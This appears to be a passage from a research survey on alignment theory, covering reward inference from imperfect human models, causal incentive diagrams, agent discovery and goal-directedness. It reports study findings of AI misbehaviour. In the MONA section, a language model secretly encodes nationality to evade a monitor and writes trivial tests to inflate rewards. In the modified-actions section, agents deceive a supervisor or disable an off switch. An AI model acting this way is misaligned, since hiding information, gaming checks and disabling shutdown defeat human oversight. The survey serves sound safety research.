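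The team then tried two additional assumptions. In one version, they gave the algorithm the true rewards for half of the tasks. It learned the planner from those, froze it, and used it to infer the remaining rewards. Shah called this unrealistic in practice, although Filan mentioned that economists have a trick that comes close. They pay people in lottery tickets, because two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to anybody who wants to win. In the other version, the team first trained the network to plan optimally, and then adjusted it to fit human behaviour. Because it started near optimal planning, it was unlikely to end up treating people as anti-rational. This starting point is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann had called for.

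Shah said that this worked reasonably well, but *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes its benefit over assuming Boltzmann rationality as very limited. Shah's team had attributed the limited benefit to the network being a brittle substitute for exact planning. Shah has since come to think better of the Boltzmann model, because it gives every action a decent probability and better actions a higher one, and he now considers those the important requirements. He still expects it to reach the wrong answer when people make systematic mistakes.

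### How much error the inference can tolerate

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to only slightly wrong values. Chan and colleagues studied this with simulated people, partly because nobody knows a real person's true reward function and so nobody can check whether a machine has inferred it correctly. They generated 20 small random decision problems, each with 64 possible reward settings, and gave the simulated people biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control. A machine that treated these people as Boltzmann-rational sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior.

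But a machine that knew the type of bias often did much better, even if it had the strength of the bias wrong. Some biases even made people easier to learn from when the machine modelled them correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible reward settings, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever they wanted, and the machine gave the true setting a probability of about 0.25, no better than a guess. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. This revealed their preferences, and the probability rose to about 0.5. Both probabilities are geometric averages.

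Chan and colleagues suggest that people might even learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task. There are limits to this because designers do not control how people behave, as Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP. People's biology, training and upbringing restrict how much they can convey about what they want, and a machine has to work with that.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one alarming result and one reassuring one. The alarming result is that, for any task with a continuous range of actions, any human model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this person by altering her behaviour at exactly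 the demonstrated actions. Hong and colleagues think a person's differences from the model are unlikely to coincide with the demonstrations this way in practice.

The reassuring result is an upper limit on the average error:

E[squared error in the reward parameters] ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's behaviour in the situations she encounters, and c measures how sharply behaviour distinguishes one reward from another. Halving D halves the limit. The proof assumes strong log-concavity, which roughly means that making chocolate more rewarding never makes someone who prefers chocolate more likely to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this condition fails.

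A linear limit can still be very loose. Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on D for cases where the machine's model is wrong about how much people care about later rewards. Suppose a person has five possible actions, rewards no larger than 1, and a discount factor of 0.98 per step, while the machine's model uses 0.99. The formula allows D to be as high as 500, although a model that gave all five actions equal probability would have a D of at most about 1.6. For far-sighted people, reassurance therefore has to come from experiments.

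Hong and colleagues ran those experiments in three grid worlds and three versions of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Some simulated demonstrators misjudged how the world worked, some undervalued the future, and others were still learning the game. In each case, small errors in the human model produced small errors in the inferred reward. The team also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred reward became more accurate as the researchers changed the human model from a near-perfect pilot into a copy of these players.

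However, the unknown reward in every test was a single number, either the value of reaching a goal or the position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues also assume that exactly one reward setting fits the demonstrations best, which rules out the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the limit when its conditions fail could get a catastrophically wrong answer without knowing it.

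### Which errors are harmless

In a 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate prove that a machine using the Boltzmann model can have β wrong and still rank all behaviour correctly. It can also be wrong about the shape of people's errors and still identify the best behaviour, as long as people take every action sometimes and the best action most often. The model that treats people as perfectly optimal is not robust to any error. None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong beliefs about the effects of actions.

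In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give nearly correct values. In 2024, they showed that this is not guaranteed. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all behaviour identically. If the assumed discount rate or the assumed effects of actions are even slightly wrong, a distance below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed, and at 0.5 the two reward functions have almost nothing to do with each other. They also prove that, for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward, arbitrarily small changes in the observed behaviour can produce very large errors.

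A tiny error in the discount rate can matter a great deal. Suppose a machine assumes that a person discounts the future by 0.95 per step. At that rate, receiving 95 now and repaying 100 at the next step is worth nothing to her, so the machine can add such loans, in any size, to the reward function it infers and still fit her behaviour perfectly. If her real rate is 0.96, each loan is worth −1 to her, and a loan a million times larger is worth −1 million, so large enough loans would outweigh everything she cares about.

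A sensibly designed machine might never include such a strange reward function among its candidates. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidates could avoid some of these failures, but add that the true reward function would have to remain among them. This remedy for a wrong model of the human therefore relies on realizability again.

Skalse and Abate also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error. Two reward functions can have almost identical parameters but rank all behaviour in opposite orders, if one is a tiny positive multiple of some reward and the other a tiny negative multiple. This objection to the general theorem is fair, but it is weaker against the Lunar Lander results, where an error in the parameter is a distance from the pad. Skalse and Abate's own theorems concern only the worst case. They rule out a guarantee for all reward functions, but do not show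 that a typical inference goes badly wrong.

### Safety margins

Russell reportedly hopes that cognitive science can keep pace with AI. That hope depends on better models of humans leading to better inferences about their values. Hong and colleagues found that they did in simple tasks, but Skalse and Abate show that this is not guaranteed in general. Progress in cognitive science would also be hard to judge from predictions of behaviour alone, because Armstrong and Mindermann's opposite descriptions predict behaviour equally well.

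Learning from what people say, as Shah proposed, doesn't strictly escape this ambiguity either. Talking is behaviour, and the same statements fit a sincere person and a person who always says the opposite of what she wants equally well. But almost everyone would reject the
second description, and designers could build in the assumption that people mostly mean it when they say, for instance, that they do not want to be murdered. Shah's argument is best read as a proposal to make that normative assumption, which is reasonable.

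Shah still criticised assistance games because their safety margins might be very narrow, so that a slightly wrong human model could lead to a slightly wrong reward function and then to catastrophe. His critic gave the example of a short computer program that might bring about a wonderful future, but that nobody is likely to write today because nobody knows what to type. A machine that treats people as Boltzmann-rational over everything they could type would take their failure to write it as evidence that they do not want that future. The critic added that words are vague, and that people can compare possible futures well only if they know what those futures contain.

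A small error in the learned reward can also have large consequences. Hong and colleagues bound the error in the reward because they cannot bound the resulting harm. Some environments greatly amplify small differences between the learned reward and the true one, and a powerful machine could create new environments as it worked.

Shah suggested that designers use an AI system's own abilities to improve the human model while they can still switch the system off. This requires an off switch that works before the human model is right, which the uncertainty approach cannot guarantee. If narrow margins were the only objection to assistance games, Shah wanted a large part of the field to keep working on them while others looked for approaches with wider margins.

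Ignoring friction is an ordinary idealisation when a little friction changes the answer only a little. Assuming the wrong β is harmless in the same sense, and so were several more realistic errors in the simple tasks that Hong and colleagues tested. Realizability therefore looks like a normal simplifying assumption for machines that do limited jobs under supervision. It is much less safe for a machine that will act on its conclusions about human values and no longer accept correction. The choice of human model then determines which of people's actions count as mistakes, and making that choice correctly is much of what the critics mean by the hard part of alignment.

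The critics are therefore right about what the assumption contains, but the field did not ignore it. Dragan, who co-wrote CIRL, also co-wrote the papers with Shah, Chan and Hong. The Lunar Lander researchers could measure their machine's mistakes because they placed the landing pad themselves, but with human values, nobody has an independent record of the right answer to check the machine against.

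## Incentive criteria in causal influence diagrams

An analyst drawing a causal influence diagram takes the machine's objective as given, and so does not have to infer anyone's values. Everitt and colleagues define four concepts for what the machine would have reason to observe or influence, and give a test for each that uses only the diagram's arrows.

### Four concepts and their tests

In the table below, X is any variable in the diagram other than the decision, and an observation is useless if the arrows guarantee that the agent can ignore it without doing worse.

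| Concept | X has it if | The graph permits it if |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | seeing X before deciding would raise the best expected utility the agent can achieve | X could tell the agent something new about a utility node that its decision affects |
| Response incentive | every optimal policy would change its decision in response to some change in X | a directed path leads from X to the decision, after deleting the arrows from useless observations |
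| Value of control | the agent could achieve more if it could also choose how X behaves | a directed path leads from X to a utility node, after the same deletion |
| Instrumental control incentive | the decision affects expected utility by way of X | a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node |

The test for value of information uses d-separation, the standard rule for reading dependence off a causal graph. Information can travel along or against the arrows on a path, but it stops at any node whose value the agent already knows. The exception is a node that two arrows on the path point into, where information passes only if the agent knows the value of that node or of something it affects.

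Everitt and colleagues illustrate the two concepts about information with a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their hypothetical cohort, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the student's education and later grades. Gender affects none of these. The system's inputs are each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of its predictions. The high school has value of information, but gender does not. Race does not either, because it affects grades only through the school, which is already an input.

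But race does have a response incentive, since a path leads from race through the high school to the prediction. The system therefore has an incentive to treat applicants differently by race without seeing their race. If the university hides the high school from the system, the response incentive disappears, but race gains value of information, so the system would use an applicant's race if it could learn it.

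A response incentive can also be desirable, for instance when the variable is a shutdown button.

Value of control is a poor guide to what an agent will try to do. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) used it in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* under the name "intervention incentive". Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that it includes things the agent cannot bring about. For example, a chess program would always benefit from controlling whether its opponent resigns, even if it has no way to cause a resignation. The instrumental control incentive also requires that the agent's decision can affect the variable.

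Its formal definition uses a counterfactual. Suppose the agent makes its optimal decision, but X alone takes the value it would have had under some other decision d. Writing U(X_d) for the resulting utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d) | what the agent sees] ≠ E[U | what the agent sees]

### What the arrows can establish

Everitt and colleagues prove that each test is sound and complete for diagrams with one decision. Soundness means that if the graph fails the test, no choice of numbers consistent with the arrows creates the incentive. Completeness means that if the graph passes, at least one choice does. For the instrumental control incentive, Carey, Langlois and colleagues prove completeness by letting every variable on the path copy the one before it, so that the utility equals the decision. A path therefore shows that the incentive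 is possible, but not that any particular system has it, which makes it much weaker evidence than a missing path.

The 2019 paper acknowledges that the graph can overestimate incentives. It cites a theorem that, where the graph permits two variables to be dependent, they are dependent under almost all probability distributions, and it suggests that a similar result probably holds for incentives. Even then, many of those incentives could be too weak to matter, and the arrows don't show how strong they are.

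Carey's game with the sign error shows that a robot's incentives can depend on the payoffs as well as the structure of the diagram. The correct and faulty robots have the same diagram, because the error changes a payoff but no arrow. The diagram permits a response incentive on the human's order in both cases, but only the correct robot has one.

### The recommender with numbers

The content recommender from the first section shows how these tests can help a designer. Here are some invented numbers for it. Users are either moderate or angry, and the system can see which. It shows each user either measured posts, which leave opinions unchanged, or inflammatory posts, which make half of moderate users angry. Angry users stay angry whatever they read. The number of clicks per 100 posts depends on the posts and on the user's opinion tomorrow:

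| | Moderate tomorrow | Angry tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Measured posts | 30 | 20 |
| Inflammatory posts | 20 | 60 |

Suppose the system's utility is the number of actual clicks. A user who is moderate today will click on 30 posts if shown measured ones, and on an expected (20 + 60)/2 = 40 if shown inflammatory ones. An angry user will click on 20 measured posts or 60 inflammatory ones. The policy that maximizes clicks is therefore to show everyone inflammatory posts.

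Moderate users like inflammatory posts less than measured ones, so showing them inflammatory posts increases clicks only by making some of them angry. If a moderate user sees inflammatory posts but keeps the opinion she would have had after measured posts, expected clicks fall from 40 to 20. Under the counterfactual definition, the system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on tomorrow's opinion.

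In the redesigned version, the utility is the number of clicks that a separate model predicts from today's opinion. For a moderate user, the model predicts 30 clicks on measured posts and 20 on inflammatory ones. For an angry user, it predicts 20 and 60. The choice of posts no longer affects the utility through tomorrow's opinion, so the best policy gives each group the posts it already prefers. If half of the users start out moderate, average actual clicks fall from 50 to 45.

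The original version also shows how a graph can overestimate an incentive. Its arrows allow today's opinion to have value of information, but the best system shows everyone the same posts, so it gains nothing from knowing who is angry.

The arrows also don't show whether the best system will make anyone angry. If inflammatory posts anger a moderate user with probability q, they earn 20 + 40q clicks on average, which is more than the 30 from measured posts only if q is above 1/4. At q = 0.1, the best system shows her measured posts. It still has an instrumental control incentive on her opinion, because those posts would get an average of 29 clicks if she had the opinion that inflammatory posts would have given her. But here the system benefits from leaving her opinion alone. The formal definition covers both this case and the one where the system benefits from making her angry, so designers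 who find this incentive still need the probabilities and click counts to tell whether it is harmful.

The redesigned system can also change opinions as a side effect, which the definition excludes by design. If moderate users clicked on 35 inflammatory posts instead of 20, the system would show them inflammatory posts and make half of these users angry, even though it gains nothing from their anger. Later work on objectives that exclude chosen causal paths also has to deal with such side effects.

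The redesign also depends on how the click model is trained. Suppose the company trains it on records of moderate users who read inflammatory posts all day. Half of them became angry, so the records show an average of 40 clicks, and the model predicts 40 for the next moderate user. The system then shows her inflammatory posts, just as before, even though the designers' diagram still has no path through tomorrow's opinion. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict clicks on posts offered individually. Carey and colleagues warn more generally that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy.

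The 2019 paper applies similar reasoning to a system that gets a reward for answering questions correctly. If it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may panic and make the prediction true. Stuart Armstrong had proposed flipping a coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer and the system gets no reward. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system gets a reward if the answer is correct. The system can gain reward by influencing the world only if the diagram has an arrow from its answer to the world and another from the world to its reward. The second arrow is missing on heads, and the first is missing on tails.

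### What the analyst has to supply

Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2019 that their theory "sacrifices some details to the benefit of elegance". They meant that it uses the structure of a situation and leaves out the exact probabilities. The tests also assume:

- a correct causal graph;
- decision and utility nodes that the analyst has identified in advance, although how to identify them is a research problem of its own;
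- a single decision;
- an optimal agent whose utility is the one in the diagram.

The 2019 paper gives an example of how a graph can be wrong. In Super Mario World, a player can make the game run arbitrary code by choosing the right sequence of moves. An analyst who drew the diagram from the game's official rules would include no path from the moves to the mechanism that calculates the reward. The test would then show no incentive to tamper with that mechanism, although an agent could in principle use the moves to give itself any score. As with the cocoa left off the kitchen robot's list, the analysis is valid only for the possibilities that someone included.

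Everitt and colleagues reply that designers often know the arrows because these follow from how the designers built the system and its objective. When designers are unsure, the analysis is simple enough to repeat for several possible graphs. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) introduces a "causal Bayesian game" to represent uncertainty about the causal structure. These approaches help with doubts the analyst already has, but the true graph must be among the candidates. Causal diagrams are also poorly suited to representing situations where one event changes which variables affect each other.

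The assumption of an optimal agent is less of a problem for this debate. The 2019 paper concedes that perfect rationality is almost always unrealistic, but defends it as a limit that agents approach as they become more intelligent. The assumption should therefore be more accurate for the very capable machines that critics worry about most.

### Several decisions

The restriction to one decision still allows multi-step problems, because that decision can be the choice of a whole policy for a Markov decision process. But treating a policy as one decision hides how an early action might set up a later one.

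van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, extend the test for value of information to several decisions. Their graphs have to be soluble, which means that the agent can find the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. An agent that remembers all its past observations and decisions meets this condition. They apply the test to CIRL and find that the human's actions can have value of information for the robot, which formalises the claim that it has an incentive to learn from her. However, they treat her policy as a fixed part of the environment, which leaves out her reasons for teaching the robot. They left the other three concepts to future work.

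Forgetful agents are harder to analyse. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) describes an agent that sees a coin flip and makes a first choice, then forgets the coin but can see what it chose. Its second choice earns 1 if it matches the coin. The agent can always earn 1 by copying the coin in its first choice, but if it couldn't see that choice, it could expect only 0.5. Existing criteria could not determine whether seeing the first choice was useful in this graph. The paper proves that part of the leading criterion is necessary, but whether the whole criterion is complete remains open.

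Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) found in *MONA* that a trained language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, left itself a similar note. The model rewrote a loan application and then decided whether to accept it. The applicant's nationality affected how the loan performed, and a monitor checked the model's notes for any mention of nationality. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to encode the nationality secretly in the rewritten application so that it could use this information in its decision.

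Their alternative, also called MONA, trains the agent to maximise only the reward for its current action. To make it plan ahead, an overseer adds an approval reward based on how useful the action seems for the future, without waiting to see the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues apply the instrumental control test to each action separately. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state, reward and approval at the current step.

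They tested this prediction by having the same model write test cases for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests that all had the same output, so its code could pass them easily. It earned high rewards but did badly on better, held-out tests. The MONA version earned lower rewards but wrote better code. In a small grid world, MONA also prevented an agent from blocking a camera to score twice.

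These experiments are good evidence that incentive analysis can help designers predict what training will produce. However, Farquhar and colleagues built the environments to exhibit the problem, and the language-model environments had only two steps. MONA does not remove the incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action. It may also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer does not understand, and Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

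In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) extend the underlying models to recurring decisions by an agent whose memory is part of the model. They aim to build and solve economic models, and do not offer new incentive tests. They leave systems with several agents to future work.

### Several agents

Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) in 2003, with separate decision and utility nodes for each agent. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses them to represent games in which all players share a reward, as the two players in an assistance game do. It gives one player an additional reward to steer the group towards a preferred equilibrium. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) covers what agents believe about one another's beliefs.

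This work lets analysts draw many situations that a diagram with one decision cannot represent, so the charge that nobody went beyond one decision is wrong. But analysts also need incentive tests for these situations, and progress there has been much narrower. Van Merwijk and colleagues listed extending their incentive results to several agents as future work, and the papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern representing and solving games.

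### Goals that differ from the utility node

A more serious omission is the possibility that a trained system doesn't pursue the utility in its diagram. Suppose designers train the recommender on predicted clicks, but it learns to pursue actual clicks, perhaps because the two usually agreed during training. It would show moderate users inflammatory posts, because that would raise expected clicks from 30 to 40. The designers' diagram would show no incentive to change opinions, since its utility node is still predicted clicks. They could find the incentive by redrawing the diagram with actual clicks as the utility, but only if they knew what the system had learned to pursue.

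Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. MONA removes the reward for multi-step exploits, but a system that has acquired a "character" in training may still pursue exploits that its reward does not encourage. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) similarly calls analysis with causal influence diagrams descriptive, and argues that an incentive affects behaviour only if it enters the agent's own decision problem.

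Whether it does is partly an empirical question. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) introduces a benchmark for language-model agents that includes two versions of a task. Both permit the same action, which helps the agent reach its goal in one version but is useless in the other. Comparing how often an agent takes the action in each version shows whether the action's usefulness affects the agent's behaviour, which can't be learned from a diagram's arrows.

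Theorists have also tried to define what an agent intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy, from instrumental control incentives, which concern whether optimal policies would benefit from controlling a variable. It proves that the two have the same graphical criteria, so the graph alone is not enough to tell them apart. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that what it means for an agent to have a given intention is "up for negotiation". If that is right, two analysts could draw different utility nodes for the same system and reach different conclusions about its incentives.

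## Finding the agent instead of assuming it

Whoever draws a causal incentive diagram marks which node is the decision, so analysts can agree on that node even when they disagree about the utility node. CIRL also specifies its players in advance. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) object that real agents have no such markings.

"Embedded Agency" compares two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only on the screen and affects only through the controller, and he can hold the whole game in his head. Most theories of rational agents describe an agent like him. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is too small to store an accurate model of it, and she is made of the same material as everything else, so other things can alter her and she can alter herself.

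An example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which considers every environment a computer could simulate and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI defines intelligence only by making the agent far bigger than its environment, and so leaves out problems that differ in kind from the ones it solves. AIXI is also impossible to run, but they don't object to that, because they accept that a useful theory may describe something nobody could build.

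In an assistance game, too, the machine has to pick out the humans whose wants it is learning, and Demski and Garrabrant doubt that merely decent object recognition would be enough. They also imagine playing CIRL with a toddler, who may be too confused to count as pursuing any goal and may seem to want almost anything if the helper frames its questions in the right way.

### An experiment that identifies agents

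*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) replaces the marking with an experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that would change its prices if its customers became more price-sensitive is an agent.

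Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent by itself, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The same goes for most machines trained by reinforcement learning, because training adapts when actions have different consequences, but the finished policy usually doesn't. A language model may be able to adapt without retraining if its prompt describes the change, and the *Instrumental Choices* benchmark tests something close to this.

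Kenton and colleagues illustrate their method with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but because of ice it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. An ordinary graph has three nodes in a row: the choice D, the position X, and the utility U, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not.

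A mechanised causal graph gives each of these a second node, called its mechanism, which represents the rule that produces it. D's mechanism is the mouse's decision rule, X's is the chance of slipping, and U's is where the cheese tends to be. An arrow between two mechanisms means that changing one rule changes the other.

Going right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. The algorithm then works as follows:

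1. Change one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and let the mouse learn about the change over many rounds. If the cheese is now on the left with probability 0.9, the mouse does better by going left. It also does better by going left if the cheese stays put but the ice makes it slip three times in four. The decision rule therefore gets two incoming arrows, one from the cheese's mechanism and one from the ice's.
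2. For each arrow, cut the first variable off from everything it affects and see whether the mouse still responds. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops responding to the ice, so position matters to it only as a means. The cheese affects nothing else in the graph, so the mouse still responds to that.
3. Cut the mouse's choice off from its effects. If the choice no longer affects where the mouse goes, it stops responding to the cheese as well, which shows that it had been responding for the sake of a result.
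4. Call an arrow that passes both tests terminal. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves its mechanism. Here D is the decision and U is the utility.

### What the experiment requires

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that experimenters can set each mechanism to any deterministic rule. Setting mechanisms this way is feasible for a simulated mouse, but much less so for a company or a deployed AI system. The basic procedure can also require many experiments. To test for one arrow among 20 two-valued variables, experimenters may have to try all 262,144 combinations of the other 18, although Kenton and colleagues mention more efficient methods.

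The experimenters also have to choose the variables, and the labels depend on their choice. If they leave out the cheese, the algorithm labels the mouse's position as the utility, and if they leave out the mouse's choice, it labels the position as the decision. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that experimenters can clearly measure and intervene on, but they have no method for discovering the relevant ones. A causal route that nobody thought of, like the moves that run arbitrary code in Super Mario World, is as easy to miss here as in a hand-drawn diagram.

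The algorithm also fails on assistance games. The human and the robot share a utility, which violates one of the five assumptions, and the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues hope to separate such players by accounting for what each remembers. As published, the method cannot recover the distinction between human and robot that CIRL assumes.

The algorithm does catch mistakes in diagrams that look reasonable. Paul Christiano had questioned incentive analysis because of one way of drawing an actor-critic system, in which a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor follows its advice. If the analyst marks only the critic as an agent, the diagram shows no instrumental control incentive on the environment or the reward, although the system as a whole is trying to influence both. The algorithm finds two agents, so the analyst knows the single-agent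 test does not apply. A coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent shows the incentives correctly.

Mechanisms also explain what goes wrong with the redesigned recommender when the company trains its click model on past users. If people reacted differently to posts, the records would change, then the predictions, and then the recommendations. The ordinary diagram does not show this chain. Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentive analysis is reliable only if no mechanism except a decision rule depends on another mechanism. Tom Everitt, lead author of the original criteria, co-wrote this correction, which counts against the claim that the field never repaired its omissions.

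### Actions that others can override

Even an agent with a known boundary may not control which actions are executed. In a standard Markov decision process, the action the agent chooses is always executed. In practice, a supervisor may override a robot, or damaged motors may change what it does. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, add a function to the decision process that gives the probability of each executed action, given the state and the agent's policy. Because the function can depend on the whole policy, it can represent a supervisor who inspects the agent before letting it act.

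In their main experiment, an agent can do a task in simulation or in reality. Doing it properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor makes the real one abort, which earns −3. Each learning algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs:

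| Learning algorithm | Where the agent goes | Its policy in simulation | Its policy in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, but the supervisor stops it |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Do the task properly | Exploit |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa value each action as if the agent's own later choices will be carried out, so they ignore the supervisor. Empirical Sarsa learns from the actions that actually follow, so it accounts for future interference but not for interference with its current action. Evolution strategies select the whole policies that get the most reward, and here the policy that gets the most reward deceives the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that get caught may be preferable, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

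However, an agent that ignores people overriding its actions also ignores damage to itself, unless its designers can represent the damage as part of the environment. In two further tests, the algorithms that left an off switch alone also drank whisky that made their later moves erratic, while the algorithms that avoided the whisky disabled the switch.

A diagram can describe the physical situation correctly and still predict the wrong behaviour, because the agent's incentives also depend on how it learns. Langlois and Everitt therefore draw different diagrams for different learning objectives. Their convergence proofs cover only simple algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action.

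### Recovering a model of the world from an agent

If analysts cannot draw the causal graph themselves, they might be able to get it from a capable agent. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent which copes with enough changes to its environment must have learned how that environment works. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The agent makes one decision, which does not affect the environment, as when a doctor assesses a patient's risk.
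- The analyst knows the utility function.
- Some change to the environment would change the best decision.
- The agent knows which change has occurred, and decides optimally after every local change and every random mixture of them. A local change resets or transforms a variable without regard to the others.

For almost all such problems, the agent's decisions are then enough to recover the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the utility, including variables the agent never observes. If the agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible by up to δ, the recovered model is only approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and it may omit weak causal links.

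An invented example shows the idea behind the proof. An agent scores 1 for taking an umbrella on a rainy day or leaving it at home on a dry one, and 0 otherwise, so it should take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above one half. Experimenters tell it that they will force rain with probability p and otherwise leave the weather alone. Suppose the agent starts taking the umbrella once p reaches 0.375. If r is the natural chance of rain, then 0.375 + 0.625r = 0.5, so r is 0.2. Similar experiments on other variables, such as clouds, would show how those variables affect the rain.

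Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar theorem for agents whose actions do affect the environment. The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities must stay the same over time, and the agent must see the full state. The agent follows instructions, which can be sequences of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines an estimate of each transition probability P, with

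error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and infers from its action which one it can achieve more reliably.

For a transition with probability 0.25, like the mouse's slip, and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.065 if the agent can handle sequences of 101 subgoals. If it can handle only two, the limit is about 0.65, which gives almost no information. For a transition with probability 0.001, the limit at 101 subgoals is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be good at long tasks without having learned how likely a rare accident is. If an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, even perfect performance guarantees nothing about its model of the world.

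*World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows how to take an agent that fails and construct a mistaken model of the world in which its behaviour would count as competent. The theorem also gives a minimum size for the error in at least one of the model's transition probabilities. An observer may therefore find it hard to tell whether an agent is incompetent or has false beliefs, much as Armstrong and Mindermann found that values are hard to separate from biases.

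Richens and Everitt present their theorem as an answer to doubts about whether causal methods are practical. They argue that formal definitions of deception, intent and incentives need causal models, which are hard to learn, but that a sufficiently capable agent must already have one that analysts can extract. This only partly answers the known-structure objection, because the agent must already be very capable and analysts must be able to question it about a large range of changes or goals. Both theorems also assume that someone has already separated the agent's actions from the rest of the world, so they can help analysts learn how the environment works but not find the boundary between it and the agent.

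### Measuring how far a system pursues a goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. They ask how well a given utility function predicts what a system does. For each level of expected utility the system could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. The system's score depends on how much better the best of these policies predicts its behaviour than random guessing does. In a Markov decision process, this amounts to finding the value of β, the rationality parameter, that best fits the behaviour.

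A mouse that always goes right scores one bit for the goal of getting cheese, and a mouse that goes each way half the time scores zero. One bit is weak evidence, since a mouse choosing at random would also go right half the time, but the evidence builds up over many decisions. The measure counts behaviour that leads to the lowest achievable utility as well as the highest, so a mouse that always went left, away from the likely cheese, would also score one bit. A high score therefore shows that the cheese helps predict the mouse's behaviour, but not that the mouse wants the cheese.

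Researchers who test language models also have to distinguish a lack of ability from a failure to use it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) first uses subtasks to measure what each model can do, then checks whether the model fully uses those abilities in a larger task. Most of the models tested, which came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, did not, especially when gathering information. Much stronger models have been released since.

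*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also looks for information about goals in a model's internal activations. The agent it studied coped well with altered tasks of the same difficulty and with goals that required intermediate steps, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour. In both studies, the researchers knew which system to test and had candidate goals in mind, so neither shows that Kenton's method can find an unmarked agent inside a language model.

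### Agents that reason about themselves

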